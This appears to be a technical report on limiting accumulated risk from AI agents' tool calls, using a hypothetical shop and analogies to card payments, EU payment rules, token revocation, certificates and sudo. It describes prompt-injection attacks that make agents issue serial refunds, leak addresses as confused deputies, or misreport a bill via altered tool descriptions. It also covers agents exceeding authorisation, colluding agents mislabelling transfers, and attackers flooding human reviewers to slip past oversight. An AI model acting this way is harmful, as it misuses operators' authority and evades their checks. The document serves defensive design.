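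An automated audit doesn't reliably find harmful logs. In one difficult case, with a few harmful logs hidden among about 600, Meerkat did better than chance in only 10% of runs at its lowest level of effort and 50% at its highest, which used 13 times as much computation for reasoning. A single automated audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and repeating it may be worthwhile.

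*Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's logs against them. This could save the shop some of the work of writing rules, but it can't detect harm that the instructions don't cover.

### Acting on what the audit finds

An audit can also fail after the reviewer has noticed a problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. A language model commented on each test conversation, and a separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled confirmations, but the gate passed all 100.

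In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described problems with confirmations or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of these under "brand voice". The scores didn't affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The study covers one company's product and doesn't show that every note was correct, but any business could make the same mistake by sending audit findings to a report that nobody has to act on.

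The shop should decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of finding and who is responsible. For a single wrong lookup, staff might only need to check whether the information left the shop and warn the customer. If the same fault appears twice, someone should change the rule at the enforcement point. If a tool returns more data than its task requires, the shop should withdraw it until a developer has narrowed what it returns.

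The shop can also move calls to a stricter tier, but it has to consider the workload. If it found repeated misuse among the 3,000 unmatched lookups and sent them all for approval, reviewers would have 25 more hours of work a day. It would do better to have the enforcement point refuse these lookups automatically unless a member of staff has opened a task for that order.

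## Can low-risk calls add up to serious harm?

The tiers grade calls one at a time, but some harm comes from a series of calls. Even if every call is in the right tier and passes the right check, together they can still do something the shop would never have approved. Sorting single calls more carefully doesn't solve this. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting accumulated access one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

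### Two sequences at the shop

The shop lets refunds of up to £50 run on a lease. Suppose a bug or a prompt injection makes an agent issue 102 refunds of £49 each, for a total of £4,998. That is almost as much as the hotel's refund, but no manager sees any of these refunds. The agents in Deochake's shutdown test made four calls a second, and at that speed the refunds would take about 26 seconds. The revocation window is 40 seconds, so all the money could go out even if someone stopped the heartbeats after the first refund. A limit of £2,000 a day on refunds without approval would stop the series after 40 refunds, at £1,960.

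In the second sequence, an agent looks up some customers' addresses and then replies to a customer. The shop allows both steps without approval because the agent needs them to answer ordinary questions. If the reply contains other people's addresses, the shop has leaked them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore advises companies to review an agent's abilities in combination as well as separately.

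Prompt injection can connect the two steps. An instruction hidden in the customer's message can make the agent request both the lookup and the reply. These calls run with the shop's credentials, so the customer can use the agent to query a database they can't query themselves. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without authority gets it to misuse its authority.

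Data can leak through many small reads as well as one large one. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that lists a database's records through many small queries. An agent can also infer something that no single source contains. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that none of those tools would reveal on its own.

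### Limits for a whole task

The main reply to this objection is to limit what an agent does over a whole task. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the AI company Perplexity that does this. In one example, an injected log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

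Before a task begins, a language model reads the user's request, extracts any limits stated in it and assigns the task to a category. RATION adds rules based on records of earlier tasks in that category. The examples below apply its rules to the shop:

| Rule | Where it comes from | Example | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed values | The request | Reply only to this customer | Block |
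| Limit per call | The request | Refund at most £50 at a time | Block |
| Total limit | The request | Refund at most £100 in this task | Block |
| Allowed tools | Earlier tasks | Use only tools that similar tasks used | Block |
| Activity threshold | Earlier tasks | Make about as many changes as similar tasks did | Hold the call and warn the agent |

The activity thresholds cover all tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of earlier tasks in the category did not exceed. If the category has fewer than 20 earlier tasks, the threshold is the highest value on record.

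A program with fixed rules then checks every call. If a call would exceed an activity threshold, the program holds it and tells the agent to reread the user's request. The agent can drop the action or propose it again. After each warning, the program multiplies the threshold by 1.5 so that a long but legitimate task isn't stopped at every further call.

An agent can therefore exceed an activity threshold by insisting after each warning. If the threshold starts at ten changes, the warnings come at the 11th, 16th, 23rd, 34th, 51st and 76th, so the agent can make 100 changes after six warnings. The shop needs a total limit that blocks refunds. It can use activity thresholds for quantities where an unusual number is only a reason for suspicion.

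RATION also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. At the shop, the request comes from a customer, who could write that refunds of £5,000 are fine, so the shop should take its limits from its own policy.

### What RATION gained and what it cost

Du and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks in which the agent reads material containing hidden instructions. Each cell gives the rate without a defence, followed by the rate with RATION:

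| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION interfered little with ordinary work. The largest drop in performance, five percentage points on AgentDyn, is well within the margin of error of about 12 points. Tool Filter, a stricter defence, let only 11.2% of the attacks on DTap succeed, but the agent completed just 27.3% of its tasks under attack. On DTap's telecom tasks, an agent with RATION used about a third more tokens than one without a defence.

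These gains may be smaller with newer models. Du and colleagues used GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the other benchmarks, partly because attacks still succeeded against these models often enough to test a defence.

To find out which rules mattered, they added one group at a time and measured the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Rules in force | DTap, telecom tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
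| Allowed values and limits per call | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Total limits added | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Allowed tools added | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Activity thresholds added | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Rules about single calls produced most of the improvement. Total limits and activity thresholds together account for about a third of it on AgentDyn and 7% on the telecom tasks, although adding the rules in a different order could change these shares. On AgentDyn, adding the activity thresholds lowered the share of tasks completed without an attack from 70.0% to 63.3%. The shop should therefore add limits on accumulated risk to its rules about single calls.

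RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, the user asked for a web page that was missing. Without a defence, the agent went beyond its authorisation in 83.3% of runs, for example by trying addresses nobody had asked it to visit. With RATION, it stayed within its authorisation in every run.

On the telecom tasks, attackers who knew how the system worked could revise each attack over as many as 200 attempts, and their best method raised the success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%. All the successes from these repeated attempts relied on altering a tool's description, which RATION assumes nobody can do. In one case, the altered description made the agent report a bill of $75.89 as $80.00. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%. Podala Narasimha's stored hashes would also detect such changes.

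### Keeping three abilities apart

A total limit works well for refunds but poorly for the leak, since one read and one message may be enough. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts the combination instead. Until models can reliably recognise prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities in a session:

- **A:** process untrusted input
- **B:** access sensitive systems or private data
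- **C:** change something or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the operator needs another reliable way to check them. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but the rule's third ability is broader because it includes changes such as refunds or deletions.

Meta uses the example of an agent that manages someone's email. A spam message could make it collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The operator can prevent this by letting the agent read only emails from trusted senders, by denying it access to private data, or by letting it email only trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

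An agent can also change its abilities during a session. At the shop, it could compare courier prices on the web, then lose its outside connection before opening any customer records. It must not regain the connection in that session, because the instructions it read on the web may still be in its context.

The shop's customer-service agent needs all three abilities for nearly every conversation. Restricting its recipients wouldn't be enough, because the customer may be the attacker. The shop can instead narrow the second ability, so that the agent reads only that customer's orders and replies only to the address on file. A successful injection could then send customers little more than their own data. This depends on verifying the customer's identity, since an impostor could otherwise obtain someone else's orders.

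Meta offers the rule as a design guide and reports no tests of it. It also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. A bug could issue 102 refunds without any untrusted input, so the shop still needs the total limit.

### Showing the agent fewer tools

Another way to break up a harmful sequence is to withhold the tool for one of its steps. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) does this with a method called risk-aware causal gating. An agent that only has to summarise an email never sees the tool for sending one, while an agent that has to reply sees it only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

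The method needs a description of what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The software uses these descriptions to search for a route from the current situation to the goal, and prefers the route with the lowest score:

score = total cost of the steps + λ × total risk of the steps

Low-risk tools have a risk value of 0, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. The operator chooses λ, the weight given to risk. Suppose an agent can reach its goal with one high-risk step or three low-risk steps, and each step adds 1 plus λ times its risk value to the route's score. If λ is 0, the high-risk route scores 1 and the low-risk route scores 3, so the software chooses the high-risk route because its score is lower. If λ is 2, the scores are 9 and 3, so it chooses the low-risk route. Any medium- or high-risk tool on the route stays hidden until the agent has the required authorisation.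 If no trusted step can supply that authorisation, the software requests outside help.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on invented tasks with 100 simulated tools. Their worst-case agent obeyed every injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible:

| Tools the agent could see | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All of them | 100% |
| Those it could run at that point | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step, ignoring risk | 25% |
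| Those chosen by risk-aware causal gating, with λ at 2 | 0% |

The agent still completed every task with λ at 2, but with λ at 0.5 it failed half of the tasks that required an authorised risky action. The results for the last two methods were the same, 25% and 0%, with each of seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.

The results are so uniform mostly because of how the researchers built the test. The 25% figure arises because exactly 20 of the 80 tasks used for the attacks contained a dangerous shortcut, and no agent can call a tool that the software withholds. When injected text could forge the authorisation, the method's failure rate also rose to 25%. The simulated tools also treat reading an email as approval to delete it, which would be far too permissive for a real inbox.

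Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk levels describe single tools and miss tools that are dangerous only in combination. The method also doesn't check how an agent uses a tool once the agent can see it. At the shop, it would keep the refund tool away from an agent that is answering a question about delivery dates. But that agent needs both to read an order and to send a reply, so the method couldn't separate the two.

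### Several agents, one limit

A total limit can fail if each agent keeps its own count. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives the example of two agents with a shared budget of 10. Each checks only its own spending and spends 6, so together they spend 12 although neither check was wrong. If 20 agents at the shop each applied the £2,000 limit separately, they could refund £40,000 a day.

The shop could give each agent a fixed quota of £100, but then an agent with many complaints couldn't use what the others had left over. It could instead keep one ledger for all of them. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe how this works. Before each refund, the ledger checks the following condition and reserves the amount in one indivisible step:

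money reserved + money spent ≤ limit

Because the check and the reservation happen together, two agents can't both claim the last £50. If the payment service doesn't confirm a refund, the ledger counts the money as spent until someone finds out what happened. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) adds a rule that an agent that loses its connection may spend only from a share set aside for it.

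Wei and Xiong prove that the total then stays within the limit however many agents take part and however often they retry. But the proof covers only one task at a time. If each customer conversation has its own £100 limit, someone who opens 50 conversations could collect £5,000, so the shop also needs a limit across all conversations.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that all reacted to the same price alert. Each could spend up to $50,000 per order, while the company was willing to risk $250,000 in total. With only the per-order limits, the company exceeded its total limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. A shared ledger kept every run of the main test within the total limit. Stopping all purchases once losses reached that limit worked less well, because the agents had already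 placed the orders by then. With delayed information, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

The ledger allowed only 14% of the purchases proposed during the rush, and later routine purchases had to wait for a new budget period. The ledger also depended on correct estimates of how much money the company could recover from each purchase. When colluding agents labelled non-refundable transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

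These figures come from a simulation, but shared triggers also occur in tests with real models. In AgentDojo's records, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that the same planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84% of runs on average, even though the agents had different tasks. The shop should expect one well-placed injection to affect many of its agents at once.

### Tools that can do almost anything

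Counting calls works only if each call does a limited amount, and a command line has no such limit. One command can read a file, and another can start a program that reads every customer record and sends the results elsewhere, but a counter would record each as one call. Du and colleagues acknowledge that tools that accept free-form commands give their system less to check.

Reading a routine command like "make clean" may not reveal what it does. The agent can also use the command line to get around restrictions on other tools. If the shop removes the email tool but leaves a command line with open internet access, the agent can still send data out.

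For these tools, the limits have to apply where the effects occur. The database can restrict how many customer records an agent reads in an hour, whether the request comes from a lookup tool or a script. The network can block unknown destinations, and the payment service can cap total refunds. Zhou and Zhang describe similar systems that check a browser's outgoing requests or confine the programs behind an agent's tools. An agent that doesn't need a command line, like the one answering the shop's customers, shouldn't have one.

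### Flooding the reviewers

Limits on accumulated risk can create work for the people who approve calls. Once the shop's agents have reached the £2,000 daily limit, every further refund waits for a manager. An attacker could exploit this by triggering many borderline requests and hiding a harmful one among them.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated such an attack on a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. A cautious system sent the reviewer 88% of the harmless actions, and a selective one sent 26%. After 50 harmless actions, the hidden dangerous action got past the cautious system's reviewer 40% of the time. The selective system's reviewer began to miss it only after about 100 harmless actions.

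In a related simulation with the same capacity, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action. The best setting sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. These results follow from the assumed decline in attention, which Turan did not measure in people. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people who saw fewer prompts were no better at blocking excess actions, though the sessions were short.

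*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer for each risk tier. If requests exceed it, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The shop's managers normally spend about 40 minutes a day reviewing 20 high-risk calls. If an attacker caused 200 more, reviewing them would take about six hours and 40 minutes longer, and a manager trying to finish by the evening would have to rush.

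The shop can avoid this by letting the extra requests wait. It can also allow each customer only one pending request at a time, and show managers when many requests have the same cause. The attacker would then need 200 customer accounts to fill the queue, and honest customers might get their refunds a day late.

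## What do payment cards and other graded access systems show?

Card terminals haven't always had a fast or reliable connection to the bank, so the card industry had to work out which payments could go ahead without one. Its rules also cover small payments that add up, and banks have measured how much fraud gets through. The designers of online accounts, web certificates and the Unix command sudo have similarly had to decide how long to rely on an earlier check.

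### How a chip card gets approval offline

When a customer inserts a chip card, the terminal can approve the payment offline, go online to ask the bank that issued the card, or decline. Chip cards follow a common standard called EMV, and *EMV v4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* covers the checks behind this decision. According to ID TECH's *Terminal risk management*, a device that always goes online, such as a cash machine, can skip these checks.

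The simplest check is the floor limit. If a payment is at or above the limit, the terminal sets a flag that normally sends it to the bank. Visa requires a floor limit of zero on US terminals that should always send payments to the bank, because every amount is then at or above the limit. The terminal can also add up recent payments from the same card, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a purchase.

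Some payments below the limit go online at random, and larger ones have a higher chance. Verifone, which makes terminals, lists settings for the floor limit, a lower threshold and the selection percentages. Below the threshold, the chance equals the target percentage. Between the threshold and the floor limit, it rises in a straight line:

chance = target + (maximum − target) × (amount − threshold) ÷ (floor limit − threshold)

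Suppose the floor limit is £50, the threshold is £20, the target is 10% and the maximum is 60%. A £15 payment has a 10% chance of going online, a £35 payment has a 35% chance and a £49 payment has a 58% chance.

The third check counts consecutive offline payments. The card numbers its payments, and the terminal compares the current number with the number at the last online approval. *Credit card details help*, an online guide, describes two limits on this count. Above the lower limit, the terminal tries to go online but may still approve the payment offline if it has no connection. Above the upper limit, the issuer may want the terminal to decline any payment that can't go online.

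The terminal then combines the results with rules from its own bank and from the card's issuer. The card makes the final decision, but it can only make the outcome stricter. It can require online authorisation or decline when the terminal proposes offline approval, but it can't approve a payment offline when the terminal proposes going online. Separate settings determine what happens when the terminal can't reach the bank, so the banks can choose which problems make a payment fail closed.

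A payment that goes online resembles a high-risk tool call with an automated approver. An offline payment is closer to a medium-risk call on a lease, except that the permission expires after a set number of payments rather than a set time. The bank receives offline payments later and can examine them then, as in an audit.

The shop could add such a counter to its heartbeats. If the enforcement point allowed each agent only five changes between heartbeats, a stopped agent could make at most five, however fast it worked. Ordinary work would rarely reach this limit, since all the shop's agents together make about one change every nine seconds.

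Random selection would help with small refunds. With the settings above, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of an agent's first two £49 refunds went to a manager. An attacker who knew this could switch to £19 refunds, and on average nine of them, worth £171 in total, would go through before one was selected. Reviewing a fifth of the shop's 80 small refunds a day would take a manager about 32 minutes. The approval screen would need to show the agent's other recent refunds, because a single £49 refund looks harmless.

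Card payments are easier to check than an agent's tool calls at the shop's enforcement point. A payment decision depends largely on one amount, and text on a receipt cannot make a card's chip ignore its counter. The shop would have to keep its counter at the enforcement point, because an agent has no protected chip.

### When an EU payment can skip strong authentication

The bank's online check of the account doesn't prove that the right person is paying, so EU law requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The payer must supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

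European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, lets banks and other payment providers skip this step in certain cases. The main ones are:

| Payment | Limit per payment | Limit since the last strong authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless in a shop | €50 | €150 in total or five payments |
| Low-value online payment | €30 | €100 in total or five payments |
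| Fare or parking fee at an unattended machine | None | None |
| Payee on the payer's trusted list | None | None |
| Repeat of the same amount to the same payee | None | None |
| Online payment that the provider rates as low-risk | €100, €250 or €500 | None |

Adding someone to the trusted list or starting a series of repeat payments requires strong authentication.

For contactless and low-value payments, the provider can limit either the total spent or the number of payments. Read literally, the €150 limit on the total covers only previous payments, so a thief with a stolen card could make four contactless payments of €50 before needing the PIN. If the bank counts payments instead, the thief could make five. Either way, the limit keeps the loss to €200 or €250, even though each payment is small enough to go through without a PIN.

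The last exemption in the table depends on the provider's own record. The provider must score each payment and check for warning signs in real time, including unusual spending, malware and an unexpected location. It must also keep its fraud rate at or below a reference rate, which is stricter for larger payments:

| Largest exempt payment | Permitted fraud rate, cards | Permitted fraud rate, credit transfers |
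|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates the rate over a rolling 90 days:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent online payments ÷ value of all online payments

The fraud rate also includes payments made with strong authentication and stolen money that the provider later recovers. Suppose a bank handles €100 million of online card payments in a quarter and €50,000 is fraudulent. Its rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt low-risk payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €70,000, the rate is 0.07% and the bank must tell its regulator immediately. After two such quarters in a row, it loses the exemption for payments in the €250 band. It can use the exemption again once it gives the regulator evidence that its rate was at or below the permitted level for one quarter. Auditors who are independent of the bank's operations check the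 figures every year, and an outside firm must do so in the first year and at least every three years after that.

Payments that need strong authentication correspond to the high-risk tier. The regulation ties each authentication code to a specific payment, much as the digest ties a manager's approval to one refund. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code works once and becomes invalid if either changes. For a batch of payments, one code can cover the total and the named payees. Similarly, if a faulty lamp led to 60 refunds, the shop could let a manager approve one fixed list instead of 60 requests.

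Contactless and low-value payments resemble the middle tier, because they rely on a recent check that is valid for only a limited amount of use. Fares and parking fees are closest to the low tier, although the provider still monitors them for fraud.

The shop could also copy the practice of tying lighter checks to good results. Suppose its 80 small refunds a day average £25 each, for a total of £180,000 a quarter. A ceiling of 0.13% of that total would allow £234 of wrong refunds, or about nine out of 7,200. If wrong refunds exceeded the ceiling, all refunds would need approval until the rate fell again.

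The shop would find that rate harder to measure than a bank would. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar payment will often complain, but a customer who gets a refund they weren't owed probably won't. The shop would have to look for wrong refunds itself, and if it checked a random 10% of refunds, it would miss all nine wrong ones about 39% of the time.

### Fraud with and without strong authentication

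The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (EBA and ECB, 2025), from the EU's banking regulator and central bank, covers the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Payment fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before. Card fraud accounted for €1.3 billion, or 0.033% of the value of card payments.

Under the tiered rules, providers applied strong authentication to only 40% of electronic card payments, but these made up 64% of the value. Within the EEA, the fraud rate for card payments was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to shops whose bank was outside the EEA, it was three times as high by value.

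These comparisons don't isolate the effect of authentication, because providers choose which payments to exempt. For credit transfers, the fraud rate was higher with strong authentication. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks using it for larger or riskier transfers, which also attract more fraudsters. The shop could likewise see more bad calls in the approval tier of its own records, but that wouldn't mean approval made the calls worse.

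The figures for individual exemptions are more useful for sorting. These are the rates for card payments without strong authentication in the second half of 2024:

| Exemption | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|
| Contactless in a shop | Less than 0.005% |
| Online, trusted payee | 0.02% |
| Online, rated low-risk by the provider | 0.08% |
| Online, low value | 0.11% |
| Online, recurring | 0.13% |

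Online payments of up to €30 had a higher fraud rate than payments that providers had rated as low-risk, even though those can be as large as €500. A low limit reduces the loss from each fraudulent payment, but it doesn't make fraud rare. Small contactless payments in shops had far less fraud, probably because a thief usually needs the card itself. The shop should likewise consider both the amount of a refund and how the request arrives. A £20 refund to a customer who has signed in is safer than one to somebody who only supplied an order number.

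Strong authentication can also fail to prevent fraud when the payer is deceived. In 2024, fraudsters manipulated the payer into making the payment in 74% of fraudulent credit transfers by value. The right person authenticated, saw the amount and sent the money to a criminal. A manager approving a tool call can make the same mistake if she believes a false story about 100 broken lamps, however securely she signs in.

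### Who pays for a mistake

A payment provider that uses an exemption to skip a check takes on the liability for unauthorised payments, which gives it a good reason to be careful.

In practice, customers still bear much of the loss from payment fraud. They bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024 and about 85% of losses from credit transfer fraud. Providers covered more than 80% of card losses in Ireland, while customers in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania often bore over 70%. The EBA and ECB suggest that some countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in ways that leave customers with the loss. If the law treats every authenticated payment as authorised, a customer who is tricked into making one may get nothing back.

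The EU is changing these rules. On 29 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation and an accompanying directive by 27 votes to none. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) explained a few days later that Parliament still had to vote. The new rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, 2026). They give victims of impersonation fraud a right to a refund and require monitoring by both the payer's and the payee's provider.

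Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR* reports that the main exemptions will stay, with more detail on how to apply them. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* reports that the law will treat a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster starts or changes it, which increases providers' liability.

The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) adds a check at the receiving end. If the payee's provider has clear and incontrovertible reasons to suspect fraud, it must withhold the money from the payee and send it back. If it fails, the payer doesn't bear the loss unless they acted fraudulently, and the provider has to prove that it followed the rule. An unusual payment alone isn't enough to justify suspicion. This protects honest customers from a bank that blocks every unusual payment, and an operator whose software flags unusual tool calls could adopt the same principle.

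Most businesses that use agents have no common definition of a wrong tool call, no duty to report how often one occurs and no standard procedure for refunds. The shop can partly make up for this by keeping its own records and agreeing with its software supplier on who pays when an automatic approval goes wrong.

### Fresh proof during an online session

Online banks also vary their checks within a single visit. A customer can look at a balance after a simple login but needs stronger proof of identity to send money to a new payee. Asking for fresh proof before a sensitive action is called step-up authentication.

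Under the EU regulation, a bank may show a customer their balance and the last 90 days of payments without strong authentication, provided that the customer has passed it for this purpose within the last 180 days. The 180-day limit was 90 days until a 2022 amendment. Customers always need strong authentication the first time they view this information online. Once a customer has authenticated to access their account online, the bank must end the session after at most five minutes of inactivity.

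RFC 9470, an internet standard from 2023, defines how other online services can request a step-up. The service rejects the program's token and specifies how strong or recent the user's sign-in must be. The program then sends the user to sign in again.

Letting a customer view a balance on the basis of an earlier identity check is like letting an agent call a tool under a long lease. Step-up authentication, which requires a further check, corresponds to the high-risk tier. But an agent can't supply a fingerprint, so it has to wait for a person, and the step-up becomes synchronous approval. If the operator stores the password where the agent can use it, the second check adds no evidence to the first. Even if the user signs in herself, that shows only that she is present, not that she has agreed to a particular refund.

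### Longer tokens with pushed revocation

Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, issues access tokens that last one hour by default. When a token expires, the user's program requests another, and Entra checks whether the account is still valid. Until then, a service may continue to accept the token. In Azure DevOps, a platform for software teams, a deleted account could therefore keep its access for up to an hour, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for that product.

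Microsoft tried shorter-lived tokens but found that they made its products less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes the approach the company chose instead. Services such as Exchange Online, which handles email, subscribe to warnings from Entra. When an administrator disables an account, for example, Entra notifies the service, which then rejects the account's token and tells the user's program to return to Entra for a new one.

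In an example from Microsoft's *Secure with CAE*, a token has 75 minutes left when Entra detects that someone has stolen the user's password. The service blocks access immediately, and the user has to sign in again. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the service doesn't need to ask Entra about every token, because Entra reports changes to it. Microsoft made continuous access evaluation (CAE) generally available in January 2022.

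With events to end a session early, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. How quickly access ends depends on what has changed:

| Change | Documented delay | Changes by the shop's agents in that time |
|---|---|---|
| The user moves outside the permitted network addresses | None | 0 |
| An administrator disables the account or revokes its sessions | Up to 15 minutes | 100 |
| An administrator changes a group or an access policy | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy updates | 9,600 in a day |

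An operator trying to stop an agent quickly could easily overlook the delay in the last row. Removing the agent from the group that may edit orders might not take effect until the next day. Microsoft advises administrators who need an immediate result to revoke the user's sessions as well.

The token works like a lease, the event works like a revocation message, and the new sign-in resembles the high-risk tier. An enforcement point that stops receiving heartbeats refuses the agent after about 40 seconds. But if a revocation event is lost, the service could keep accepting the token for up to 28 hours, enough time for 11,200 changes at the shop.

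Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer token lifetimes "aren't necessarily good", although it finds Microsoft's reasoning sound under the right conditions. It also recommends binding tokens to a device so that stolen ones are harder to use. The shop could combine pushed events with heartbeats. An event would usually stop an agent sooner, but if the event got lost, the missing heartbeats would stop it.

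Microsoft's events are also designed for people. They cover deleted accounts, changed passwords, newly enabled extra authentication, revoked sessions and high-risk users. None is triggered when an agent starts sending parcels to the wrong addresses. A person can clear the challenge by signing in again, but an agent that has lost its authority shouldn't be able to restore it by itself.

### Web certificates that browsers couldn't reliably revoke

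When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate. This is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this only helps if browsers receive news of the revocation.

Browsers used to check a site's certificate with the authority when they opened the site. If they got no answer, they usually accepted the certificate anyway, because the authority's server could be slow or offline. Refusing every certificate until it responded would have cut people off from thousands of working sites. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything until a guest has signed in, including the server that could confirm the hotel's own certificate.

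The policy failed when it mattered most, because an attacker who can place a false site between the browser and the real one can usually also block the browser's request to the certificate authority. In 2012, Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared such a check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome stopped making most of these checks and instead downloaded a list of important revoked certificates.

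Another method, called stapling, resembled a cached heartbeat. The website fetched a signed and dated status from the authority and sent it with the certificate, so the browser didn't have to request it separately. The status could remain valid for up to ten days. But browsers generally didn't require the status, so a thief with a stolen key could leave it out. A heartbeat works only because the enforcement point rejects calls that arrive without one.

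Since revocation was unreliable, the industry shortened the life of the certificates themselves. A shorter life also limits the harm when a domain changes hands and the old owner still has a valid certificate. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities set common rules, voted to reduce the maximum from 398 days in stages. It also limited how long an authority can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain:

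| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

If a browser never learns that a certificate was revoked, a key stolen on the first day stays usable until the certificate expires. Under the final limit, that is 47 days instead of 398. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, also offers certificates that last about six days. The forum's rules don't require a revocation mechanism for certificates that last seven days or less, because they expire so soon.

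The drawback is that a site that could renew once a year will have to do so about eight times, so its owner needs software for the job. If a renewal fails and nobody notices, visitors see a warning, just as lost heartbeats can stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

A certificate resembles the lease in the middle tier, and the domain check resembles the slower approval behind it. Certificate lifetimes don't carry over, because an agent can do a lot of damage in six days. The shop also has less reason than a browser maker to let calls through when a check fails. A browser maker has to keep millions of unrelated sites working, whereas the shop controls its own enforcement point and can tolerate a few late address changes. Like a heartbeat, a certificate gives no assurance about conduct, since a fraudulent shop can have a valid one.

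### A password that lasts five minutes

The Unix command sudo lets a user run a command with an administrator's powers. It requires the user's password, then allows more such commands without it for a set period, which is five minutes by default and 15 on some systems. An administrator can set the period to zero, so that sudo prompts for the password every time, and a user can end the period early.

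Sudo has something like all three tiers. Ordinary commands run without it, administrator commands run without a new prompt if the user recently entered a password, and the first administrator command after a break requires the password again. Sudo also normally logs the commands run through it, so someone can review them.

The password check that sudo remembers covers much more than a lease should. A user might enter the password to read a protected log file, and for the next few minutes the same check would cover a command that erases the disk. Administrators can restrict which commands a user may run, but sudo doesn't distinguish between commands by how much harm they could do. A coding agent working in the same terminal may be able to use the developer's password check to run a command the developer never saw.

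The clock also restarts whenever someone uses sudo, so a program that runs a sudo command every four minutes could keep its access all day on one password. The shop's leases don't have this problem if a separate program signs the heartbeats.

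## How should latency, revocation speed and oversight cost be balanced?

Banks can set their limits using years of fraud data. The shop has no such data, but it can make a first estimate with a simple cost model. The model below is an illustration, not a published result, and its dollar prices are invented.

### The best length for a lease

A lease has two costs. Each renewal uses some computing and network traffic, so short leases cost more to run. Long leases give an agent more time to act after the shop has withdrawn its permission. The model needs five quantities:

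- *T*, the length of the lease in hours
- *c*, the cost of one renewal
- *r*, the number of revocations an hour
- *a*, the number of calls an hour
- *h*, the harm done by one unwanted call

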